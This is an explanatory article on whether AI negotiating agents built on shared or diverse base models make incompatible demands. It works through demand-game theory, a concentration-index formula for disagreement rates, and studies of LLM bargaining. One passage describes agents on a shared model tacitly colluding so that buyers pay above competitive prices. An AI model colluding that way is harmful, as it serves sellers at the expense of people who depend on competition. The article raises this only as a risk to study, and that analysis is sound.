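# Shared or diverse AI models and the risk of incompatible demands between agents

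## How shared AI models could prevent or cause incompatible demands

Incompatible demands are claims by two parties that add up to more than there is to divide, so neither gets a deal. Suppose a seller would part with a machine for anything above 400, and a buyer would pay anything up to 500. A sale creates a surplus of 100, which the price divides between them. Both sides leave the bargaining to AI agents. The seller's agent claims 55 of the surplus and insists on a price of at least 455. The buyer's agent also claims 55 and refuses to pay more than 445. No price satisfies both, so the sale falls through, although any price between 400 and 500 would have left both sides better off.

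The two agents may well run on the same AI model. If copies of one model have the same idea of what a buyer and a seller should each get, they may make incompatible demands less often than agents with nothing in common. But they may also share a habit of asking for too much, which would make incompatible demands more common. Which effect is larger depends partly on the model mix, the share of agents that run on each model.

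### The demand game

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, reduced this kind of bargaining to a single move. Each of two players claims a share of 100 without knowing the other's claim. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it claimed, and nobody gets the rest. If they add up to more, each gets only what it would have had without a deal, which in the simplest version is nothing. Economists call this the demand game.

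The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a one-move game can be a useful model of real negotiations, even though negotiators trade offers back and forth. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews his argument. A negotiation with a fixed deadline has a last moment when each side must state a final position without hearing the other's reply. At that moment the two sides are playing something very like the demand game, and both know from the start that this moment will come.

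A Nash equilibrium is a pair of claims from which neither player gains by changing its own claim alone. One example is a claim of 55 by the seller and 45 by the buyer. If the seller raises its claim to 56, the total is 101 and it gets nothing. If it lowers its claim to 54, it gets 54 instead of 55. The buyer can't gain by changing its claim either. The same is true of 50 and 50 or 80 and 20. Every exact split is an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what it would have had without a deal (Kamijo, 2023, *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game*). If claims are whole numbers and neither player gets anything without a deal, there are 101 such splits. There is also an equilibrium in which both players claim all 100 and get nothing, because neither can do better by changing its claim alone.

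So a player can't work out which split to aim for from rationality alone. A seller who expects the buyer to claim 45 should claim 55, and so should a buyer who expects the seller to claim 45. Both agents in the opening example may therefore have reasoned correctly.

Game theorists have tried to single out one split. Nash made the limit uncertain, so that claims totalling slightly more than 100 still have some chance of success. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues explain in *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993) that the equilibria that can produce a deal then all lie close to the split that maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. Kamijo arrived at the same split by asking which equilibrium is less risky to play when each side is unsure what the other will do. For players who care only about money and would get nothing without a deal, the product is largest at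 50 and 50 (2,500, against 2,475 for 55 and 45).

The answer changes, however, if the seller could get 20 elsewhere. The product is then highest when the seller gets 60 and the buyer gets 40. If only the seller knows about the 20, its agent claims 60 while the buyer's agent claims 50, and these demands are incompatible even though both agents applied the same theory correctly.

### Conventions and focal points

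People mostly avoid this calculation by following conventions. In bargaining, a convention is a rule that assigns a share to each role, such as an equal split or 55 to the seller. Conventions can be arbitrary and still work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving on the right in the United States, where driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it.

Demands can be incompatible when the two sides follow different conventions. In the table below, each player follows either the equal split or the rule that gives 55 to the seller.

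| | Buyer claims 50 (equal split) | Buyer claims 45 (55 to the seller) |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller claims 50 (equal split)** | Deal: 50 and 50 | Deal: 50 and 45, with 5 unclaimed |
| **Seller claims 55 (55 to the seller)** | No deal | Deal: 55 and 45 |

If the seller claims 50 and the buyer claims 45, 5 goes unclaimed, but if the seller claims 55 and the buyer claims 50, the whole surplus is lost. Each side therefore needs strong confidence that the other will make the lower claim before making the higher one. The seller does better on average by claiming 55 than 50 only if the chance that the buyer claims 45 is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. The buyer does better by claiming 50 than 45 only if the chance that the seller claims 50 is above 90%.

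Where no convention exists, a focal point can serve instead. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that some solutions stand out, and that each side can expect the other to notice them too. Two army commanders who want to halt without fighting may both stop at a river, though nobody proposed it and it may favour one of them. When two people divide money, the equal split stands out in the same way.

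Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Mehta and colleagues (1992) in which players coordinated well when there was one obvious way to split the money, and less well when there were two. Pairs of players made simultaneous claims on £10, which they could win only by pooling four aces dealt out between them. The number of aces each player held made no difference under the rules. When each player held two, 95% claimed £5, so about nine in ten random pairs would have matched exactly. When the aces fell three to one, players could split the money equally or in proportion to their aces, £7.50 to £2.50, and they divided over which to follow. Of those with one ace, 48% still claimed £5. Of those with three, 12% claimed £7.50 and another 24% claimed £6. If these players were paired at random, their claims would add up to more than £10 at least 17% of the time.

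A group's history can also establish a convention. Binmore and colleagues had people play ten practice rounds of a demand game against a computer that steered them toward one of four bargaining solutions. The steering worked for all four and easily displaced the norms people had brought into the laboratory. Two of the four solutions then did not last through the next 40 rounds against human opponents. When asked afterwards what was fair, the groups tended to name something close to the outcome they had reached.

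### What agents on one base model have in common

Training gives AI agents a history of this sort, and many agents can share the same one. A negotiating agent is typically built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, with added software that lets it send offers and accept terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make such models. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. People often use "base model" more loosely for the refined product that other firms build on.

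Developing a leading AI model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most firms that want a negotiating agent build on somebody else's model. They may adapt it only slightly. The cheapest way is to give the model written instructions before each negotiation, stating which side it acts for, the highest price it may pay, and what it must keep secret. A firm may also fine-tune the model on records of its own past deals. The model keeps what it had already learned about fair prices, or about how hard a seller pushes, unless these additions override it. The other firm in the negotiation may be using the same model with different instructions.

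Copies of one model give the same answer unusually often. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving the same answer as a partner they could not talk to. Independent copies of a model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of humans. When rewarded for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for humans. Pairs of different models showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

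This is encouraging for bargaining only up to a point, because the demand game rewards compatible claims rather than identical ones. Two copies that both claim 55 get nothing. The copies need a rule that depends on the role, so that the seller's and buyer's claims add up to 100 or less. A model's overclaim is the sum of its claims in the two roles, minus the whole. If the overclaim is above zero, two copies of the model make incompatible demands.

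Evidence on how much models claim is mixed. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including the demand game. Anthropic's models claimed 32 to 41% of the total, while OpenAI's newest models claimed more. Against other models, average claims mostly lay between 32 and 51%. At those levels, incompatible demands should be fairly rare, and value is more often lost because agents claim too little. For example, two agents that each claim 41 out of 100 always reach a deal but leave 18 unclaimed. However, the averages don't show occasional high claims, and the game has no buyer or seller roles.

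An agent's role seems to affect its share of the surplus. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, the buyer got 37.9% of the surplus when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played both sides, so the model has not learned to split the surplus equally between buyers and sellers. However, Ballestero and colleagues cite a bargaining study by Imas and colleagues (2025) that found no sign that outcomes become more uniform when AI bargains instead of people.

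### Two opposed expectations

The argument for shared models is that two agents running on the same model would follow the same convention when they bargain, even if that convention favored one side. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) warned in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that agents trained separately by different developers may follow incompatible norms of fairness. The risk is greatest when the two sides stand to gain different amounts and no symmetrical solution serves as a focal point.

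The case against shared models is that copies also share faults. A model that claims 55 out of 100 whichever side it is on never reaches a deal with its own copy, but it does with a model that claims 40. A mixed population is better off here, and each additional firm that adopts the first model makes things worse.

A model monoculture is a population in which most agents run on the same base model, or on models that behave alike. The term comes from farming, where farmers who plant a single crop can lose all of it to a single pathogen. Computer-security researchers borrowed the comparison before *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applied it to employers and lenders who all screen applicants with one algorithm. The paper shows that two firms can each gain by switching to a more accurate shared ranking of candidates, yet hire worse people on average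 than before once both have switched, even without an unexpected shock.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, in a more general version of the hiring model, firms choosing their own sources of advice still achieve at least half of the best possible total value. The proof assumes that advice about any two candidates is more likely to be right than wrong. The guarantee does not carry over to bargaining, where all the value is lost if the two sides' claims are incompatible.

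Monoculture can also make failures happen together. If a new version of a popular model added ten points to every seller's claim, the change would reach many negotiations at about the same time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such correlated failures, in which many agents fail from a shared cause, among the risks of networks of similar agents.

Hammond and colleagues also separate conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from collusion, where agents cooperate in settings, such as markets, where other people need them to compete. Incompatible demands are a form of conflict, and a strong shared convention would reduce them, but it could also support collusion. If all the agents in a market run on one model, and the sellers' agents hold out for 55 while the buyers' agents settle for 45, every deal goes through and buyers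 pay more than they would under competition. This collusion is tacit because the agents never explicitly agree to it. Since the agents reach a deal every time, a low rate of disagreement is not evidence against collusion.

### Steps in estimating the effect of the model mix

The quantity to estimate is the disagreement rate, the share of encounters that end in incompatible demands even though a deal was possible. A seller who needs at least 520 and a buyer who can pay at most 500 are right to walk away, so their failure to agree does not count. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, therefore separates cases with no acceptable deal from cases where one exists.

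Someone who wants to know what the model mix does to this rate can proceed as follows.

1. Specify what the agents divide and what each gets without a deal, then set up the calculation, in which the overall rate is an average over all pairings of models, weighted by how often each pairing occurs.
2. Decide which agents count as running on the same model, given that firms add their own instructions and fine-tuning, and estimate how common each kind is.
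3. Ask each model for its claim as buyer and as seller, many times over, and check whether the two claims fit together.
4. Let the agents bargain, both in same-model pairs and in mixed pairs and with the roles swapped, and count the possible deals that fail.
5. Look for causes that could make many negotiations fail at once, since an average rate does not reveal them.
6. Where agreement comes easily, find out whether somebody outside the deal, or on the weaker side of it, is paying for it.
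7. Repeat the measurements as developers release new versions and as agents adapt to one another, because a convention that holds today may drift.

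## Calculating the disagreement rate of a mixed population

A population's disagreement rate depends on how often each pair of models meets and how often their demands are incompatible when they do. In the demand game, the rules and each model's claims determine how often a pair's demands are incompatible.

O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, describes a small version of the game in which two players divide 10 and each may claim 3, 5 or 7. The rules determine the result of every pairing.

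| | Other claims 3 | Other claims 5 | Other claims 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One claims 3** | Deal, 4 unclaimed | Deal, 2 unclaimed | Deal |
| **One claims 5** | Deal, 2 unclaimed | Deal | No deal |
| **One claims 7** | Deal | No deal | No deal |

Suppose three AI models each always make a different one of these claims. The model that claims 3 runs 20% of the agents, the model that claims 5 runs 60%, and the model that claims 7 runs 20%. If agents meet at random, an agent claiming 5 meets an agent claiming 7 in 24% of encounters (60% × 20%, doubled because either agent can be the one claiming 5). Two agents claiming 7 meet in another 4%. Every other pairing ends in a deal, so the disagreement rate is 28%.

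The same method works for any number of models. Let pᵢ be the share of agents that run on model i, and let Dᵢⱼ be the disagreement rate when an agent on model i meets an agent on model j. Then:

disagreement rate of the population = Σ pᵢ pⱼ Dᵢⱼ

The sum includes every ordered pair of models, so each mixed pair appears twice and each same-model pair once. The shares should be shares of encounters, not firms, because an agent that negotiates a thousand times a month affects the result a thousand times as much as one that negotiates once. When the two sides have different roles, such as buyer and seller, Dᵢⱼ is the average of the disagreement rates when model i sells and when it buys.

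In O'Connor's game every Dᵢⱼ is either 0 or 1, because the claims never vary. Real models vary their claims from one occasion to the next, so their pairwise rates lie between 0 and 1, and finding them takes experiments.

Even in the small game, diversity can either lower or raise the disagreement rate. If every agent ran on the model that claims 7, the rate would be 100%, and moving half of them to the model that claims 3 would cut it to 25%. But if every agent claimed 5, the rate would be zero, and moving half of them to the model that claims 7 would raise it to 75%.

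### The concentration index

The formula becomes much simpler if all same-model pairs make incompatible demands (or clash, for short) at one rate, w, and all mixed pairs clash at another rate, c. Then the only other thing that matters is the chance that two randomly drawn agents run on the same model. For model i that chance is pᵢ × pᵢ, and adding up over all models gives the concentration index, H:

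H = Σ pᵢ²

A fraction H of encounters are then between copies of one model, and the rest are mixed, so:

disagreement rate = wH + c(1 − H) = c − (c − w)H

According to *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021), the economist Albert Hirschman proposed the square root of the index in 1945 to measure how concentrated a country's trade is. A few years later, Orris Herfindahl independently proposed the sum of squares to measure concentration in an industry. Ecologists call the same quantity the Simpson index, and *Assessing the Variety of a Concept Space* (2024) gives its usual interpretation as the probability that two individuals picked at random belong to the same group.

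Suppose same-model pairs disagree 5% of the time and mixed pairs 25%. The table shows the disagreement rate for four model mixes. The last column swaps the two rates, so copies of one model disagree more often than different models do.

| Model mix | Concentration index | Copies clash 5%, mixed pairs 25% | Copies clash 25%, mixed pairs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 5% | 25% |
| Shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10% | 0.52 | 14.6% | 15.4% |
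| Four equal models | 0.25 | 20% | 10% |
| A great many small models | near 0 | 25% | 5% |

For the second row, H is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and the disagreement rate is 25 − 20 × 0.52 = 14.6%. The number of equal-sized models that would be equally concentrated is 1/H, or about 1.9. Because three of the four models are small, the population is only about as diverse as one split equally between two models.

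Concentration lowers the disagreement rate when c is above w and raises it when c is below w. The size of the effect is proportional to the difference between them. If pairs of copies and mixed pairs disagree equally often, the model mix does not affect the rate.

The same calculation gives the disagreement rate for each firm. In the population with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, and with copies clashing 5% of the time, an agent on the leading model has a disagreement rate of 11% (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 25), and an agent on one of the small models has a rate of 23%. A firm that switches to the leading model roughly halves its rate, and the firms it bargains with together benefit by the same amount, since a failed negotiation fails for both sides. If copies instead clashed 25% of the time and different models 5%, the leading model's agents would fail to agree 19% of the time and the others 7%, so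 firms would have a reason to move away from the leader. But a firm also cares how much it gets from each deal, and may prefer a model that fails more often but gets more from the deals it makes.

#### When meetings are not random

The formula assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. In practice some meetings may always be between agents on the same model, for instance because one marketplace supplies the agents for both sides. Biologists have a standard way to handle this. In *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019), which follows the biologist Alan Grafen, an individual meets its own kind with probability r and a random member of the group otherwise. If a fraction r of meetings is always between agents on the same model, the share of same-model encounters is no longer H but:

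r + (1 − r)H

If r is 30%, this share rises from 0.52 to 0.664 in the population with market shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The disagreement rate falls from 14.6% to 11.7%. With four models of equal market share, the rate falls from 20% to 15.5%. A regulator who looked only at market shares would overestimate the disagreement rate in both cases.

Buyers and sellers may also prefer different models. Suppose 70% of sellers' agents run on model A, 70% of buyers' agents run on model B, and the other three models have 10% each on each side. A seller and a buyer then run on the same model only 16% of the time (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the disagreement rate is 21.8%. Pooling the two sides would give models A and B 40% each and a concentration index of 0.34, which would understate the disagreement rate at 18.2%.

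An agent can't be paired with itself, which affects the calculation in a small market. If seven of ten agents run on one model and the other three each run on a different one, each of the seven shares its model with only six of its nine possible partners. Two different agents drawn at random share a model 46.7% of the time rather than 52%, so the disagreement rate is 15.7% instead of 14.6%. The correction is negligible in a market with thousands of agents.

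#### When "same" and "different" are too coarse

Some pairs of models behave almost alike, while others behave very differently. Ecologists faced the same problem when they wanted a measure that would count two species of beetle as less diverse than a beetle and a whale. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) describes their solution, which the statistician C. R. Rao devised. It assigns a dissimilarity to every pair of species and calculates the average dissimilarity of two randomly drawn individuals. This measure has the same form as the population formula, except that it gives a species zero dissimilarity to itself. Copies of one model can still clash, so w has to stay in the calculation.

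For example, four equally common models with w at 5% and c at 25% have a disagreement rate of 20%. If two of them behave so alike that they disagree with each other only 5% of the time, the rate falls to 17.5%. If those two disagree 15% of the time, it falls to 18.75%.

Stastny and colleagues found differences of this kind among agents they had trained to cooperate. In games with a single cooperative outcome, agents trained separately typically still cooperated when paired. In games with several cooperative outcomes, separately trained agents with the same standard for a good joint outcome did slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair, and those with different standards did much worse. So c depends on whether the two models follow the same convention, and one average for all mixed pairs can hide this.

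Models also differ in w. In the population with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, suppose the leading model's copies clash 60% of the time instead of 5%, with everything else unchanged. The disagreement rate rises from 14.6% to about 41.6%, but the concentration index stays the same. The index alone can't predict the effect of a monoculture, because it reflects the leading model's share and not its behaviour.

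### How overclaim and conventions decide which pairs clash

To see where w and c come from, suppose a model claims a as the seller and b as the buyer, out of a total of 100. Its overclaim is a + b − 100, and two copies of it make incompatible demands whenever this is above zero.

How a model divides the total between its two roles doesn't affect whether its copies agree with each other. A model that claims 55 as seller and 45 as buyer has an overclaim of zero, and so does a model that claims 80 and 20, so two copies of the same model always agree in both cases.

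Whether a mixed pair disagrees also depends on which model takes which role. Suppose model X claims 55 as seller and 45 as buyer, while model Y claims 45 as seller and 55 as buyer.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's claim | Buyer's claim | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 55 | 45 | 100 | Deal |
| Y | Y | 45 | 55 | 100 | Deal |
| X | Y | 55 | 55 | 110 | No deal |
| Y | X | 45 | 45 | 90 | Deal, with 10 unclaimed |

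Same-model pairs never disagree, so w = 0. Mixed pairs disagree whenever X sells to Y, so c = 50%. If each model runs half of the agents, the disagreement rate is 25%, even though neither model is greedy and each has a convention that works among its own agents.

The totals of 110 and 90 are equally far from 100 on either side, for a reason that holds in general. Let a′ and b′ be the second model's claims as seller and as buyer. When the first model sells, the excess over the whole is a + b′ − 100. When the second model sells, the excess is a′ + b − 100. Adding the two gives:

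(a + b′ − 100) + (a′ + b − 100) = (a + b − 100) + (a′ + b′ − 100)

Both sides of the equation contain the same four claims, so the excesses in the two role orders always add up to the sum of the two models' overclaims. A mixed pair can therefore clash in at most one order if neither model overclaims, and must clash in at least one if both do.

Mixing models therefore keeps the average excess the same and only moves excess from some encounters to others. This can prevent or cause clashes, depending on how close each total is to 100.

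Agents with different conventions can still reach deals if their claims are modest. Suppose X claims 50 as seller and 40 as buyer, and Y claims 40 as seller and 50 as buyer, so each has an overclaim of −10. The claims add up to exactly 100 when X sells to Y and to 80 when Y sells to X, so both deals go through. The two conventions differ by as much as before, but no pair clashes.

A model's gap is its seller claim minus its buyer claim, which is +10 for X and −10 for Y. Two different models reach a deal, whichever one is the seller, if their gaps differ by no more than the combined amount the two models leave unclaimed when each meets its own copy. For X and Y, the gaps differ by 20 and the combined unclaimed amount is 10 + 10 = 20, so they reach a deal either way.

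With the modest claims, all pairs leave an average of 10 unclaimed. With the original claims, same-model pairs lose nothing, and mixed pairs lose 55 on average (100 in one order and 10 in the other). The modest claims are therefore better for the population if more than 10 in 55 encounters, or about 18%, are mixed.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* gives a real example of models with different conventions. The buyer got 38% of the surplus when both agents were copies of GPT-5.2, 54% when both were copies of Google's Gemini-3-Pro, and 91% when both were copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max each insisted on these shares in a demand game, a GPT-5.2 seller would claim 62% and a Qwen3-Max buyer 91%, for a total of 153%. With the roles reversed, the claims would total about 47%.

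In the actual negotiations, however, the two models reached a deal every time, and the buyer got about 59% when GPT-5.2 sold and 66% when Qwen3-Max sold. Each model evidently accepted a different outcome from the one it reaches against its own copy. So a model does not insist on its same-model outcome in every negotiation, and putting such outcomes straight into the formula would exaggerate the disagreement rate.

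### Separating shared conventions from shared greed

A model may follow a different convention from another model, which raises its claim in one role and lowers it in the other. It may also be greedier and claim more in both roles. When two copies of the same model meet, the effect of the convention cancels out because one copy's higher claim meets the other's lower one, but the effect of greed doubles because both copies claim too much.

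A game without roles isolates the effect of greed. Suppose two agents in identical positions divide 100. The average claim over all models is 47, and the standard deviation of the models' average claims (their typical distance from 47) is 6. Each model's claims also vary from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 3. For simplicity, assume that both kinds of variation follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and that two agents vary independently of each other.

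If all agents use a model whose claims average 47, two claims add up to 94 on average, which is 6 below the limit of 100. The standard deviation of the total is 3 × √2, or about 4.2, so two claims clash when their total is more than about 1.4 standard deviations above its average. That happens about 8% of the time.

In a mixture of many models, each claim varies for both reasons, so its standard deviation is √(3² + 6²), or about 6.7. The total of two claims has a standard deviation of about 9.5. The margin of 6 is then 0.63 standard deviations, so about 26% of encounters end in a clash.

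The monoculture has a much lower disagreement rate than this mixture only because its dominant model happens to be the average one. If one model drawn at random takes the whole market, both agents use it, so its tendency to demand more or less than average counts twice, and the total demand varies with a standard deviation of about 12.7. The chance of a clash is then 32% on average, higher than in the mixture, where a greedy agent often meets a modest one.

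If the average claim is 53 instead, the total exceeds 100 by 6 on average and the order reverses.

| Population | Average claim 47 | Average claim 53 |
|---|---|---|
| All agents use one model with the average claim | 8% | 92% |
| Mixture of many models | 26% | 74% |
| One model drawn at random takes the whole market | 32% | 68% |

When most models claim too much, a mixture has a somewhat lower disagreement rate than a monoculture of the average model, because some pairs include a modest agent. The rate for a monoculture of a random model is slightly lower still on average, because the winning model may be a modest one. The percentages in the last row are averages over possible winners, and the actual rate after one model has won could be far from them.

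For the earlier formula, these results give average disagreement rates over 47 claims of w = 32% for same-model pairs and c = 26% for mixed pairs. Since c is below w, concentration raises the disagreement rate. If four models drawn at random had shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, the expected rate would be about 29%.

The right comparison depends on how a model comes to dominate. If firms pick a model for reasons unrelated to bargaining, such as its price or its skill at writing code, how much it demands is more or less a random draw. If they test models for how reliably they reach deals, the dominant model is likely to demand less than a random one, and the monoculture would do better than 32%. If they choose the model that gets them the largest shares, the monoculture could do worse.

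#### How sensitive the numbers are

The spread of 6 is an assumption, but it is roughly in line with the evidence. When Affonso had 16 models play each other, their average claims were mostly between 32 and 51, which is about the spread of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 or 6. An average claim of 47 is towards the upper end of that range. If the average were at the midpoint, 41.5, clashes would be much rarer: practically none with one average model, 4% in a mixture, and 9% with a model drawn at random.

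The average claim matters more than the model mix. Lowering the average from 47 to 44 cuts the mixture's disagreement rate from 26% to 10%. At an average of 47, replacing the mixture with a randomly drawn monoculture changes the rate by only 6 percentage points. A firm may therefore avoid more failed deals by instructing its agent to ask for a little less than by changing its model.

The disagreement rate also depends on how much a model's answers vary. With no noise, copies of a model that claims 47 would never clash, and copies of a model that claims 53 would always clash. With a noise of 6 instead of 3, copies of the model that claims 47 would clash 24% of the time. Developers and users can change this variation by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies give the same answer more often at lower temperatures.

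Ballestero and colleagues also point out that agents who need to act differently but can't communicate succeed easily if they are sufficiently unlike each other or can randomise reliably. Copies of an overclaiming model have the same problem, because one of them has to claim less. With an average claim of 53 and a noise of 3, chance lowers their claims enough in only 8% of encounters.

#### Combining greed and convention

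Conventions come in when the two sides have different roles. Suppose a model's average claim over its two roles is 47 + g, where g measures its greed. As a seller it claims k more than that average, and as a buyer k less, where k describes its convention. It then claims:

- 47 + g + k as seller
- 47 + g − k as buyer

When two copies of the model meet, their claims total 94 + 2g, because k cancels. When a seller using this model meets a buyer using another model, with greed g′ and convention k′, the claims total 94 + g + g′ + k − k′. So differences in greed make totals vary more in same-model pairs than in mixed pairs, and differences in convention affect only mixed pairs.

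Let S be the standard deviation of greed across models, and K that of conventions. Ignoring noise, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the total of the two claims is 4S² for same-model pairs and 2S² + 2K² for mixed pairs, so same-model pairs vary less when K is larger than S. When the average claim is below half, less variation means fewer clashes. In that case, using the same model reduces disagreement if models differ more in their conventions than in their greed, and increases it if they differ more in greed.

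The table shows two cases, again with an average claim of 47 and a noise of 3.

| | Models differ mostly in convention (S = 2, K = 6) | Models differ mostly in greed (S = 6, K = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Same-model pairs | 15% | 32% |
| Mixed pairs | 27% | 27% |

Mixed pairs clash equally often in both cases, so an observer who sees only mixed pairs can't tell which case applies. Moving towards one model would lower the disagreement rate in the first case and raise it in the second. To tell the cases apart, the observer has to know what each model claims in both roles or how its copies bargain with each other.

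If the average claim is 53, a shared convention no longer helps on average. When models differ mostly in convention, same-model pairs clash 85% of the time and mixed pairs 73%, because copies that both overclaim still clash even if they agree about which role deserves more.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) shows why we should look at the total of two claims rather than their similarity. The experiment paired 23 models in every combination, including each model with its own copy, for a total of 276 pairs. Each pair played a demand game over one dollar for five rounds, and the players saw each other's claim and reasoning after each round. The experiment also measured how similarly two models process the same texts internally, on a scale from 0 to 1.

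Pairs of models with more similar internal processing earned more. The estimated gain from no similarity to complete similarity was 14% to 30%, depending on the texts used to compare the models. The estimate controlled for each model's general tendency to earn more or less, which should remove much of the effect of its greed.

The gap between the two players' claims, however, did not predict earnings once the analysis controlled for internal similarity. This fits the rules of the game, which reward compatible claims rather than equal ones. The benefit of similarity must have come from something other than equal claims, perhaps from better predictions of the other model's next move. But earnings also fall when agents claim too little, so the result doesn't directly show how often similar and dissimilar pairs disagree.

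### What the calculation leaves out

Unlike players of the demand game, most negotiating agents can reply to an offer, so they can revise incompatible demands. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents had up to ten rounds, and only 24 of 2,160 negotiations between copies of one model ended without a deal. All 1,440 negotiations between leading models from different companies succeeded, even though Gemini-3-Pro's first offers claimed 82 to 92% of the surplus. In a demand game, such a claim would succeed only if the partner demanded no more than the remaining 8 to 18%.

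Resolving incompatible demands takes time. The agents needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical prediction of 1.25 for perfectly rational players. They were told that a deal loses part of its value with each round, and by that measure they lost about 34% of the available surplus, mostly through delay. Software can exchange messages in seconds, so the real loss may be much smaller, and the study presents the figure as a stress test. When agents can bargain without a time limit, the formula better estimates how often their opening positions conflict than how often they fail to agree. It applies more directly to sealed bids and, for the reason Schelling gave, to negotiations with a firm deadline.

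Exchanging messages can also change how much agents claim. In the same experiment, the buyer's share in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51% when the agents could make only numerical offers. So a model's claim in a demand game without messages may differ from its claim when it can argue for it.

The formula also gives the disagreement rate only at a single moment. Agents that remember earlier negotiations may lower their claims after a failure or raise them after an easy success, which changes the pairwise rates. Firms may switch models for the same reasons, which changes each model's share of the population.

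The disagreement rate gives every failure the same weight, whether the surplus was 100 or a million, and excludes what agents leave unclaimed when they do make a deal. In the population at the start of this section, 28% of the total value is lost because demands are incompatible, and another 6.4% because some pairs claim less than the whole surplus. Estimating the total loss would require weighting each encounter by the surplus at stake and adding the unclaimed part of every deal.

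## Deciding which agents count as the same model and how common each kind is

The formula for the disagreement rate requires sorting the agents into groups and estimating each group's share of encounters. Two agents belong in the same group if swapping one for the other would barely change how often they clash with any partner. This isn't immediately visible, so the sorting starts from labels: the model's developer and version, whether a firm has fine-tuned it, the agent's instructions from its owner, and the language it negotiates in.

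Ignoring a label that matters distorts the result. Suppose that two models run 60% and 40% of the agents, and that agents clash 5% of the time when they share a model and 25% of the time when they don't. The concentration index is 0.52 and the disagreement rate is 14.6%. If half the firms on the larger model have trained it to follow a different convention, the agents form three groups, with shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. The index drops to 0.34 and the disagreement rate rises to 18.2%.

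Keeping every label, however, requires many measurements. Five models, three sets of instructions and two languages make 30 groups, and so 900 pairings of a seller group with a buyer group. A label is worth keeping only if agents that differ in it also bargain differently.

### Developer and version

Affonso, whose demand-game results appeared earlier, provides the broadest evidence on developers. The study's 25 models came from seven developers and made 826,990 decisions in 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, and the best known of these is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. The models played most games for ten rounds and could see what had happened in earlier rounds.

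Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma once. Affonso concludes that the developer predicts a model's cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does.

The developer is still a poor basis for grouping models. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, but its two smaller ones did so only about 40% of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Calculated from Affonso's published rates, differences between these three companies account for only about 36% of the variance in cooperation across their 20 models, and the rest is between models of the same company.

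Affonso also compared the wording of the models' reasoning and found that Anthropic's models closely resembled one another. Among the other models, those from the same company were no more alike than those from different companies.

Part of the variation within a company comes from new versions. The table shows how often successive models in two product lines cooperated.

| Product line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
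|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

The two lines moved in opposite directions, and neither trend holds across its whole company. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) points to a similar reversal between studies. Earlier researchers, using another game, ranked OpenAI's model the least cooperative of three, but GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four in the newer experiment. Upgrading an agent may therefore move it to a different group, so each version needs to be measured separately.

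Turning on extended reasoning mattered much less. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate went from 39.8% to 39.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's went from 28.5% to 26.5%.

#### Cooperation is not the same as modest claims

The models' cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48, but their average claims in the demand game all fell between about 32% and 51%. Affonso infers that willingness to cooperate and toughness in bargaining are separate traits. If so, a population can vary widely in willingness to cooperate while making fairly uniform claims. Grouping agents by a general test of cooperativeness would then separate models that bargain alike.

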